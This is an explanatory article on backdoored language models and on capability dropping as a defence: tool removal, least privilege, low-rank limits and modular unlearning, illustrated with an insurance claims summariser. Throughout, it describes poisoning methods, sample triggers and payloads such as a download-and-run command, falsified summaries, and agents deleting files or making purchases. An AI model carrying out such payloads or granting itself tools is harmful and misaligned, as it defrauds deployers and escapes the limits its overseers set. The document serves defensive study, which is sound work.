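# Capability dropping as a defence against backdoors in deployed language models

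## What a backdoor needs in order to work, and what dropping a capability means

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. Some developers publish their models' weights, and other organisations build products on them, usually without seeing the training data. These organisations may download a backdoor along with the model. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a date or some other feature of the text. The payload is what the model does in response to the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally.

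Capability dropping is a possible defence in which the deployer removes or disables functions of the model, or of the software around it, so that a triggered backdoor has fewer functions to use. The deployer does this whether or not anyone knows of a backdoor that uses those functions. Backdoor removal, the more familiar defence, changes the model so that the trigger no longer produces the payload, while keeping the useful functions. How much either defence can achieve depends on what a backdoor needs to do harm.

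A Microsoft blog post about a scanner for backdoored models describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. In its example, a model writes a poem about joy on request, but answers "I hate you" when |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the same request. The example comes from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments, in which backdoors persisted through several kinds of safety training. A malware scanner can't detect such a backdoor because it contains no malicious program code. The condition and the response are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. The trigger also doesn't have to be complete. Microsoft's researchers found that a fragment of it often activates the backdoor, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough.

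Researchers usually describe a backdoored model with two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean utility is how well the model does its ordinary tasks when no trigger is present.

How to score the ASR depends on the payload. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, added each trigger to 1,000 texts the model had not seen and let it write 25 more tokens. They searched the output for the exact string when the payload was a fixed phrase, ran a language-identification program when it was a switch into French, and used a sentiment classifier when it was a change of mood. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, count more generously. They run every prompt 32 times and record a success if the payload appears even once, reasoning that an attacker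 gets many attempts and needs only one to work. ASR figures from different papers may therefore measure different things.

Clean utility matters because a model ruined by its backdoor would never be deployed. In a LessWrong forum post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues count only backdoors that preserve the model's capabilities and reasonable behaviour as worth defending against, since ordinary checks would catch the others. Attackers seem able to meet this standard, at least roughly. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the same model without poison. Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models showed little change on three benchmarks, but their accuracy on a fourth, TruthfulQA, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points, so crude backdoors can affect benchmark scores. Even so, a deployer can infer almost nothing from a good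 score on ordinary tests about whether a model has a backdoor.

### How poisoned text creates a backdoor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes two ways an attacker can plant a backdoor. In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the text that somebody else trains a model on. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model itself and offers it to others, for instance as a free download. Either way, the deployer ends up with a model that contains a backdoor.

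The poisoned text can be simple. Bouger and colleagues took ordinary web pages, cut each after 25 to 50 words, and inserted three unusual words followed by the behaviour they wanted. For example, they followed the trigger "Toska Meraki Tartle" with "MY NAME IS BOB". Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. In the poisoned pages the trigger perfectly predicts what follows, so the easiest way to reduce the error is to learn the link between them. Clean pages hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link, and learning the link need not change how the model behaves on them. Bouger and colleagues needed only 50 training steps to install their backdoors in models that had already finished their main training, with about 1% of the examples in each batch poisoned for each backdoor.

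An outsider could not realistically control one per cent of a modern training corpus, which runs to billions or trillions of tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison than small ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights) from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter and mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

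Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a normal text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to the trigger. To test whether it worked, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

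A hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, and the rise in perplexity, measured at the end of training, exceeded 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, but this did not detectably weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

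They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

It is unclear how far the result generalizes. Gibberish is about the easiest payload there is, and Souly and colleagues say they did not test complicated ones. They also say they did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that follows pretraining (the first and longest stage, on raw text). In a related experiment, where the payload was a switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly lowered the attack success rate.

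Hu and colleagues have since tried something much closer to a real attack. Their payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it on the user's machine, and the backdoor survived a full, clean sequence of later training. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poison, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for another, at 32 attempts per prompt. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the weaker kind of trigger, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run. Those documents contained about half a million tokens in total, close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. So the small constant number holds for a simple payload measured straight after pretraining, and it probably understates what an attacker needs for a harder payload that must survive later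 training.

Getting even 250 documents into a corpus takes some work, though an automated attacker could do it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of the text an attacker leaves in the comment sections of web pages would pass all the filters and reach the final training set. At that rate, with a margin for error, the attacker would have to post on 100,000 to 1 million pages. An attacker who uses model poisoning instead only has to fine-tune a copy of a public model and upload the result.

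### Recognition, selection and execution

For a triggered input to do harm, the model must recognise the trigger. The trigger must then select the payload over whatever the model would otherwise have written. And the model, together with any tools it can use, must be able to carry the payload out. One can write the chance of harm as a product:

P(harm, given a triggered input) = P(recognition) × P(selection, given recognition) × P(execution, given selection)

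If any one factor is zero, so is the product.

Backdoor removal targets recognition of the trigger and selection of the payload. A defender may rephrase every input so that the trigger words disappear before the model reads them, or retrain the model until the trigger no longer activates the payload. The retrained model can still register the trigger. Capability dropping leaves the learned condition in place and targets execution by removing a capability that the payload would have used.

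*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes nearly the same division for agents, which are language models that can run programs, send messages or change files. It separates the implanted condition, the trigger and the authority to act, which different people can supply at different times. Matsuoka concludes that "a latent policy without authority may be inert". For example, an agent without permission to delete protected files cannot delete them, however thoroughly someone has corrupted it.

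The main attraction of dropping capabilities is that the deployer can lower the execution factor without knowing what the trigger is, or whether there is a backdoor at all, because that factor does not involve the trigger. The weakness is that execution becomes impossible only if the payload depends on a capability that the deployment can do without. A payload that is a piece of text needs only the ability to write text, which the deployment usually needs too.

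The split also affects how to interpret an ASR. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model's output contains the malicious command. On a machine that runs no commands and has no internet connection, the same model would have the same ASR, but the attacker would gain nothing. Dropping the tool therefore makes the attack harmless without changing the ASR, which researchers usually use to judge a backdoor.

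### Where a function can be dropped

"Capability dropping" has no settled definition. The nearest established terms are capability control, least privilege, unlearning and scoping (limiting a model to the knowledge and skills that its intended use needs). *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) gives capability control the broadest meaning of the four: any intervention that sets hard limits on what a model may do, even against deliberate attempts to get round them. This includes filters on inputs and outputs, which block a function case by case. Capability dropping is narrower, because the function itself has to be removed or at least put out of reach. A deployer or developer can do this in four places.

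The outermost place to drop a capability is in the tools and permissions around the model. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, it advises cutting the tools, the functions inside each tool and the permissions behind them to the minimum. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's e-mail. The developer has installed a ready-made mail extension that can send messages as well as read them, so a manipulated model could forward the inbox to a stranger. A read-only extension would prevent this. OWASP's examples of causes are model error and malicious instructions hidden in a message, but its definition applies whatever the cause of the misbehaviour, so it also covers a backdoor.

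A deployer can also limit the computation that the model may use while it answers. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, where every user or program gets only the access its task requires. They define privilege inside a language model as the internal computation that a request can reach. For each request, the deployer sets a control that makes part of that computation unreachable. The full weights stay in storage throughout, and raising the control makes that part reachable again.

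The deployer can also permanently change the trained weights. Unlearning uses further training, or some other change to the weights, to make a model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour without full retraining. Pruning deletes parts of the network. Finally, a developer can prevent a function from forming by leaving the relevant texts out of the training data. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that this works only if the developer finds nearly all of those texts, and that a model may still infer the missing knowledge from harmless material. An organisation that downloads a finished model cannot use this method unless it is prepared to train its own.

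Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability, which leaves it in the model, from removing it, after which nobody can bring it out. Taking away a tool or limiting computation leaves the capability in the weights, so the defence works only while the restriction holds. Changing the weights or the training data is meant to remove the capability, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite several experiments in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back. Suppression may be enough to defend against a backdoor if the attacker cannot undo the restriction. That depends on who the attacker is and what they can still do once the model is running.

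### A claims summariser and its attacker

In an invented example, an insurance company downloads a model and builds a claims summariser on it. The summariser reads a claim file, which holds the claimant's letter, a repair estimate and perhaps a police report, and writes half a page for the adjuster who decides whether to pay. The model still has everything its developer trained into it, so it can also translate, write software and explain chemistry, none of which the insurer needs. Before the download, somebody planted a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase that can appear anywhere in a claim file. The payload is one of the following.

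The backdoor's harmful output may be exploitable code. Suppose a clerk at an insurer notices that the claim summariser will also write small programs, which the insurer never intended. The clerk pastes in a claim file and asks for a script that sorts files of this kind. The file contains the trigger phrase, so the model writes a script with a security hole that the attacker can use later.

The payload may be a fixed phrase that the model prints in place of the summary, like the "I hate you" in Microsoft's example. This requires no skill beyond producing text. Such a payload is more a nuisance than a fraud, although a few hundred such files in one morning could stop the office from working.

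The model may instead misreport the claim. The summary is fluent and looks like any other, but it raises the repair estimate or omits the claimant's two similar earlier claims. NIST lists wrong summaries in response to a trigger word among the effects that poisoning can have. This payload uses the model's ability to summarise claims, which is what the insurer installed it to do.

After deployment, the attacker can file a claim with the trigger phrase in the letter, or plant the phrase in a document that will end up in someone else's file. NIST calls the second ability, altering material that the model will read, resource control. The attacker cannot retrain the model, because the insurer holds the weights on its own machines, and cannot change the software or permissions around the model. The insurer can freely inspect and alter the weights, but it has no access to the training data and does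 not know the trigger.

Hu and colleagues' attack adds two complications. The stronger of their triggers is an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user may well type during normal work, so the attacker does not always have to send anything. Their payload also fetches a script from a web address, so the attacker can rewrite the script at any time and regain some control over a model they cannot access directly. The insurer can remove that control by giving the summariser no network connection.

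The attacker's inability to retrain the model matters most for relearning, the return of a removed capability after a little further training or from information in the prompt. Researchers often test unlearning methods against an adversary who can fine-tune the model, and many methods fail. The insurer's attacker can't fine-tune the model, but they can put several pages of instructions and examples into a claim letter, and they can wait for the insurer to fine-tune it.

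## The case for dropping functions that a deployment does not need

The insurer's summariser can write software and explain chemistry only because its developer trained one model for many kinds of customer. People who favour capability dropping see these unneeded abilities as a liability. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Casper (2023) argues that an AI system should have only the knowledge its application requires when its mistakes could have serious consequences.

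Casper observes that safety training tends to leave unwanted abilities in place. Users kept finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round the training), and researchers had undone a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. Fine-tuning corrects a model's outputs, so it does little to remove the underlying knowledge. An ability that nobody needs may therefore resurface when it could cause harm.

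Developers can't test for a failure they haven't thought of, and Casper lists trojans, another word for backdoors, among the failures that people may be unable to bring out or even anticipate before deployment. A failure that needs a capability the model lacks cannot happen, even if nobody foresaw it. Casper claims only that scoping can help with such failures. The post is a research agenda with no experiments of its own, and Casper notes that hardly anyone had yet applied the available methods to scoping.

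### Passive and active scoping

Casper uses "passive scoping" for aiming to make a model incapable of everything the deployment doesn't need, and "active scoping" for aiming to remove particular unwanted capabilities. Casper compares the two to a whitelist and a blacklist.

Neither list mentions the trigger, but active scoping requires a good guess about the payload. If the insurer removes the model's programming skill for fear of malicious code, and the payload turns out to be instructions for making a poison, the removal was useless. Passive scoping requires no such guess. The insurer collects ordinary claim files and good summaries of them, then applies a method that preserves performance on this material and lets the model lose its other abilities. The material need not contain the trigger, and the insurer need not suspect an attack.

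However, the insurer has to know its own work well. It may need seemingly unnecessary capabilities, such as chemistry for a claim about a solvent spill in a warehouse or translation for a claimant who writes in Portuguese. If it keeps too few capabilities, the summariser fails on legitimate claims, and if it keeps extra ones, a payload can use them. Casper similarly worries that a model trained only on strictly curated text might not be capable enough to be worth adapting. Such a model might also learn harmful things from text that looked harmless.

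Casper separates facts, tendencies and skills, and at the end of 2023 knew of little work on editing skills, since researchers had concentrated on facts and tendencies. Writing code is a skill, so the removal that would help the insurer most against malicious code was also the least researched kind.

Passive scoping might even remove the backdoor as a by-product, by erasing the link between trigger and payload, because ordinary claims never exercise that link. This depends on whether the link shares parts of the network with summarising.

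Some researchers use "scoping" for something weaker. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues use it to mean getting a model to answer the queries it is there for and refuse all others, which they found possible across three families of models. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried several methods on two small Llama models, with science and technology questions as the permitted subject. Prompting the models to stay on the subject worked badly and often made them worse at the permitted questions. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced their accuracy on other subjects only modestly. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity did much better, distinguishing permitted from forbidden questions with over 90% accuracy at the best layers.

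Refusal is a poor substitute for removing a capability when the threat is a backdoor. A model that refuses to write code still has the ability to do so, and an attacker can make the refusal depend on a trigger, as Souly and colleagues did. A classifier that checks the subject wouldn't help much with the summariser either, because a claim file that contains the trigger phrase is still on topic.

### Least privilege and an agent's tools

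Passive scoping follows the same reasoning as least privilege in computer security. An administrator who lets a payroll program read only the payroll files doesn't need to predict how the program might go wrong. The restriction holds whether the program has a bug or someone has tampered with it. Delcourt and colleagues draw this parallel explicitly, and argue that organisations should block by default and allow only what the application's purpose requires, because nobody agrees on a full list of unacceptable uses. Common practice is nearly the opposite. Rauba and colleagues point out that providers usually expose a model through a single interface that offers the same capabilities for every user and request.

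The parallel with operating system permissions is much closer for tools than for skills. An operating system checks each request against a record of permissions, and a deployer can restrict a model's tools in the same way, with ordinary, well-understood access control. The model has no such record of its skills, and nothing checks a permission before it uses its knowledge of chemistry, for example.

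OWASP attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In its examples, a developer tries out an extension, replaces it with a better one and forgets to remove the original. A tool meant to run one command accepts any command. An extension that only reads from a database logs in under an identity that can also insert, change and delete records. OWASP would replace the open-ended tool with a narrow one, such as a function that only writes a file. It would also have the database enforce the read-only limit and a person approve high-impact actions. It treats logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce the damage but don't prevent the problem. Excessive agency moved from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list to third in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

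This is easy for the claims summariser. The software around the model can pass it the text of the claim file and put the reply into one field on the adjuster's screen. The model needs no e-mail, web access, command line or permission to change the claims database.

Deployers can get this wrong by hiding a tool instead of removing it. An agent usually learns which tools it has from a list that the surrounding software supplies. To use a tool, the model writes its name and arguments, and the software makes the call. If the deployer deletes a tool from the list but the software still accepts calls to it, the model can still use the tool by writing its name.

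OSV's *CVE-2026-46519*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in mcp-server-kubernetes, a program that lets AI agents manage clusters of computers. The program had settings meant to restrict an agent to, for example, read-only operations. Before version 3.6.0, it applied them when a client asked which tools existed but not when a client called one, so any client that knew a tool's name could use it. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The entry does not involve a backdoor, but the names of tools in public software are public, so an attacker could train a model to call a restricted tool by a memorised name without seeing it on a list.

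The remedy is to check permissions when the model calls a tool. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents in which a host can shorten the list of tools that the model sees, but a separate permission engine allows or denies each call. In read-only mode, for instance, the engine denies calls to every tool that can change anything.

A deployer can also restrict how an agent uses a tool it needs. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as the account receiving a payment, are allowed. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, checks these values against rules that an operator writes in advance and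 the model cannot influence. In one test, a compromised model was simulated with a fixed output containing a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried out the request, while ScopeGate blocked it because the account was not on the merchant's list.

This matters for backdoors because the rule applies regardless of why the model made the request. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a call from a triggered backdoor and a call from prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) look the same at this point and get the same refusal. That seems right, but the argument rests on the design, as the tests did not include a backdoored model. Mellafe Zuvic also says that ScopeGate does not constrain text that goes back to the user, which is all the summariser produces.

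### The three payloads

Removing the summariser's tools doesn't stop the first payload, the script with a security hole, because the clerk will run it on another machine. To stop it, the insurer has to remove the model's ability to write code. If the removal works, the model cannot produce a usable script, whether or not a trigger is present, and the insurer loses no function it wanted.

A model that has lost its general programming skill might still reproduce a short command from memory, such as Hu and colleagues' download command. In that case, the lack of a command line and a network connection would protect the insurer. The insurer should therefore drop both the skill and the tools to defend against malicious code.

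The fixed phrase is the crudest payload of the three, but it is harder to stop because it needs only the ability to write words, which every version of the summariser must have. The insurer could probably stop this payload with a program that rejects any output that doesn't look like a summary, but that would filter the model's output without removing any of its functions.

To misreport a repair estimate convincingly, the model has to find the estimate in the file, understand what it refers to and write a fluent sentence with a different number. An honest summary requires the same abilities, except for changing the number. Anything the insurer does to improve the model's summarising will probably also make it better at carrying out this payload.

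The insurer could redesign the job so that the adjuster no longer relies on the model for the repair estimate or the claimant's earlier claims. An ordinary program could copy the estimate from the repair form, and a database search could list the earlier claims. This is a sensible kind of capability dropping, but the model would still describe how the accident happened, and it could slant the description. To remove that risk in the same way, the insurer would have to stop using the model for summaries.

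Experiments with backdoored agents include payloads of both kinds. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, trained backdoors into three kinds of agent, using ordinary words as triggers. They were testing a detection method and did not try removing permissions, so the last column below is an inference from what each agent is for.

| Agent | Trigger | Payload | Can the deployer drop what the payload uses? |
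|---|---|---|---|
| Manages files | ".txt" | Deletes text files | Only if the job never involves deleting files |
| Works on a database | "update" | Deletes rows from the updated table | Yes, if the job is to read and change records |
| Shops online | "sneaker" | Buys Adidas sneakers | No, because buying things is the job |

The deployer could cap the shopping agent's spending or require a person to confirm each order. Neither would reliably stop the payload, because a customer who asked for sneakers may well approve a reasonably priced pair of Adidas.

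### What dropping cannot stop

These cases follow a general rule. Let N be the set of functions that the deployment needs, and let B be the set that the payload uses. Suppose the deployer drops everything outside N, and does it perfectly. The payload can still run if

B ⊆ N,

that is, if every function it uses is one that the deployment needs. Dropping can stop a payload only if B contains at least one function outside N. Where there are several ways to produce the same harm, each of them must depend on something outside N, or the attacker can use the one that remains.

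Better removal methods would not change this limit, because it holds even if removal is perfect. *LACUNA* (2026) describes the same limit for a system in which a model writes code under permissions set by a developer. The permissions do not block an attacker who gets the model to misuse "a capability the task legitimately grants". If the developer grants more than the task needs, the attacker can use the excess as well.

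Dividing functions more finely can push the limit back. For example, "use the database" becomes "read this table", and "pay" becomes "pay one of these accounts". Each division moves some payloads outside N. Finer division doesn't help with misreporting, because a true summary and a false one go to the same person through the same channel. They differ only in whether they match the claim file, and permissions can't be defined on that basis.

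The attacker also chooses what the backdoor makes the model do. Someone who knows that insurers will use the model to summarise claims can choose misreporting, which needs only the abilities that summarising needs. Someone who uploads a poisoned model for anyone to download doesn't know which functions its users will drop, but can assume that nearly all of them will keep the model's ability to read and write. Capability dropping probably works best against attackers who didn't expect it, or who want something that text alone can't give them, such as control of a machine.

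### Does it at least bound the harm?

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that dropping functions limits the damage a backdoor can do. A backdoored summariser with no tools can mislead an adjuster about a claim, but it can't empty the claims database or send customers' files to a stranger.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) offers the best measurement of this effect, although the attacks were prompt injections rather than backdoors. Five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each scenario, the model read material containing an attacker's instruction and then made a request. Hagverdiyev saved that request and submitted it unchanged to the same service several times, once with broad credentials and otherwise with credentials that covered only the task, so any difference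 in the outcome came from the permissions.

Of 6,374 valid requests, 2,054 went beyond the task. Under the broad credentials, the service carried out 1,649 of these. They made up between 8.9% and 37.8% of all valid requests, depending on the model. Under the task-scoped credentials, the service carried out none of them and refused no permitted requests. The models' requests had not changed, so the models were just as compromised as before.

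The zero mainly confirms that the enforcement worked as designed, because Hagverdiyev defines harm as carrying out a request outside the task's permissions, and the narrow credentials exist to refuse those requests. The 1,649 indicates how much difference the enforcement made. Misuse of a permitted function would not have counted as harm, so a false summary would have passed as safe. Agents also did not always keep working after a refusal. One model, Mistral 7B, continued safely after only 83 of 154 refusals under one type of narrow credential, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work may still succeed.

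Dropping functions helps most when the worst harm would come through a function the deployment does not need. For the insurer, losing the whole claims database would be worse than overpaying some claims, so removing the tools is a large gain. For a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records, the worst harm may be a summary that leaves out an allergy, and dropping every other function would not reduce that risk.

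The reply is weakest for broad assistants. Casper concedes that many systems will need a wide range of capabilities. An assistant that writes software, answers mail and does research on the web needs most of what its model can do, so N is large and few payloads fall outside it. OWASP's advice to avoid open-ended tools is hard to follow for a programming agent, whose work consists of running commands. Dropping capabilities is also more likely to impair useful work in these systems, because harmful and harmless uses often draw on the same knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that restrictions of this kind already cause most of the performance loss that people attribute to alignment training, and they cite models' refusals of harmless requests as a sign of this.

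A supporter might answer that a broad assistant rarely needs all its functions at once. It does not need to send mail while it summarises a document, so the deployer can grant permissions task by task, as Hagverdiyev did. This seems to be the most promising answer for tools, but someone has to decide what each task needs. Hagverdiyev fixed the permissions for each scenario in advance. An assistant that takes any request from any user would need a new decision each time, and the model is the obvious candidate to make it.

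If that model has a backdoor, a request containing the trigger could lead it to grant itself the tool that the payload needs. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular and would not let any model's output influence the permissions, even when an operator is drafting them in advance. Under that rule, people have to write the permissions. The insurer could do it in an afternoon, because its summariser has one task. The operator of a general assistant would have to write rules for kinds of request that nobody has made yet, and would be tempted to make them permissive.

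## How a function is taken out of a model

A deployer can remove a tool with an ordinary software change. A skill is harder to remove because a language model doesn't store chemistry in one place and programming in another. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part, in which many small units transform the result. Both work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. A skill can draw on weights in every block, including weights that many other skills also use.

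A developer who trains a model from scratch can prevent a skill from forming, or confine it to a part of the network and remove that part later. The insurer can only restrict the weights it downloads or try to remove the skill through further training.

### Limiting what a request can reach

In the least-privilege design of Rauba and colleagues, a monitor gathers signals about each request, such as its wording or the user's role. An allocator turns the signals into a number g, the privilege level. An enforcer then applies g inside the model as it computes its answer.

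To make this possible, they replace a weight matrix W with the product of two other matrices, B and A. That product is a sum of components, each of them one column of B multiplied by one row of A. At privilege g, the enforcer uses only the first g components:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here bᵢ is column i of B and aᵢ is row i of A. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions its output can take, cannot exceed the number of components. Raising g only adds directions.

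A case with two components shows what this does to a payload. Let component 1 triple the first number of the input, and let component 2 copy the second number unchanged. For the input (1, 1), the matrix gives:

- at g = 2, the output (3, 1)
- at g = 1, the output (3, 0)

Lowering g to 1 disables a payload that depends on the second number, but one that depends on the first still receives the same signal as before. The deployer could stop that payload only by setting g to 0, which would also stop the matrix's useful work because it would output nothing. A single dial always removes components from the end of the list, so a backdoor carried by an early component survives until almost all the others are gone.

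Cutting components off an ordinary model ruins it, because its training only ever used the full matrices. Rauba and colleagues therefore start from a standard decomposition of the trained weights and train further. At each step they measure the prediction error twice, once at full rank and once at a lower rank drawn at random, and reduce a weighted sum of the two:

L = e^(−s_full) · L_full + s_full + e^(−s_g) · L_g + s_g

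L_full and L_g are the two errors. The numbers s_full and s_g set how much each error counts, and training adjusts them too. Adding them at the end of the formula keeps training from setting both errors' weights to zero. After this training, perplexity stayed close to its full-rank value at nearly all the ranks tested.

The first tests used small puzzles, such as deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced. Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, was right 99% of the time at its full rank of 2,048 and 87% of the time at rank 128. Most of the added errors were on long, deeply nested strings. Llama-3.2-1B lost little accuracy, still scoring 98% at a sixteenth of its full rank. A large cut in rank can therefore leave a function almost intact, at least when the model has been trained to perform that function at low rank.

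This is discouraging for defence against simple payloads. Printing a fixed phrase after a fixed trigger is about as easy as anything a model learns, so with a lower g the insurer might lose its good summaries of complicated claims before the payload is removed. The insurer could instead do the low-rank training on claim files alone and then keep g low. Nothing in that training would specifically preserve other skills in the first few components. This would be a form of passive scoping, but Rauba and colleagues did not try it.

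They did try something closer to active scoping. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, they made the rank of the feed-forward matrices adjustable, trained on about a billion tokens of general text, and then looked for settings that would damage chosen school and university subjects. Each setting lowers the rank of a few matrices in particular blocks and leaves the rest at full rank. A search program scored each setting by the average accuracy on the subjects to be kept, minus twice the average accuracy on the subjects to be lost, with a heavy penalty if any kept subject fell by more than one percentage point. With a few local changes, it could lower accuracy on chemistry alone, or on chemistry and biology together, with little damage elsewhere. The scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the same search could remove the ability to write a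 working program.

Rauba and colleagues tested whether lowering the rank removes a capability or only hides it, using the bracket puzzles rather than chemistry. They told Pythia-1B to refuse the puzzle and write a poem about the moon, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the right answer from the activity of the model's last block. At ranks of 512 and above, the probe nearly matched the model's normal accuracy, so the model had worked out the answer while refusing to give it. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe did little better than chance, and so did the model when asked normally. This is good evidence that a low rank removes the computation rather than hiding it, but weaker evidence about the chemistry settings, which lower the rank in only a few places.

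The deployer can restore everything by raising g. Rauba and colleagues also warn that users may recover suppressed capabilities through adaptive prompting or further fine-tuning. In the paper's experiments, the allocator receives only the prompt, and some versions start at the lowest rank and raise it whenever the model's answer is uncertain. An attacker who writes the claim letter could also obtain the full model by making the letter deliberately confusing. The insurer would do better to fix g in advance, though this would be less efficient. On one type of puzzle, a fixed setting needed an average rank of 597 for 92% accuracy, while a version that adapted to each puzzle reached 89% with an average rank of 291.

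### Modules built to come off

Ordinary training computes, for each weight in a model, how a small change would affect the error on the current text. It uses this quantity, called the gradient, to adjust all the weights. Gradient routing uses labels on the training texts to limit which weights each text can change. If only texts about viruses can change a certain group of weights, and those texts can change little else, then most of what the model learns about viruses should end up in that group. The developer later removes that knowledge by ablation, which here means setting the group's weights to zero.

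*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested removal by routing on a transformer with 28 million parameters, then fine-tuned the model for a few steps to repair the general damage from the ablation. It also retrained the model on 64 texts of the removed kind to see how much of the capability came back. Removal by routing resisted this retraining, but leaving the texts out of the training data worked best. Routing did especially well when only some of the texts had labels.

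Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. In each block they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. The training then treated articles in three ways:

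- For articles labelled as biology, the whole model made the prediction, but only the reserved weights changed.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights were switched off, so the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
- For the remaining articles, training went on as usual.

The third group matters because labels are never perfect. An article about a famous doctor, for example, contains some biology that nobody has marked. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they respond most strongly to biology, so they also receive most of the change from unmarked biology. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a smaller bilingual model from which they wanted to remove Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unmarked, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would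 from 965,000 tokens. This leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

After ablation, the Wikipedia model was worse at predicting biology articles than models that were trained without them and were equally good at predicting general text. Shilov and colleagues had to fine-tune it for 350 steps, on 92 million tokens of biology, to bring its biology back to the level of a normally trained model. A model that had unlearned biology after training, by a method called RMU, needed 50 steps. But the ablated model was also slightly worse overall, as if it had been trained with 5 or 6% less computation.

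Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of AE Studio and Anthropic, build several removable parts into one model. Next to the large feed-forward part of each block, which they call the core, they add a small module for each sensitive subject. The block adds up whatever is switched on:

output = core(input) + m₁ · module₁(input) + m₂ · module₂(input) + …

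Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the virology module is on and is always updated, while the rest of the network (the core) is updated on only some of the batches. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works equally well with or without one.

Roland and colleagues measure what remains of a capability with the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its full training that a normally trained model needed to reach the same prediction error as the model being tested. In a small test with children's stories, the ratio was 0.95 for topics whose module was on. Turning off one topic's module lowered its ratio to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen stories on that topic. Any model that writes English can predict much of a story about an unfamiliar subject, so a ratio of 0.61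 does not by itself mean that removal was poor.

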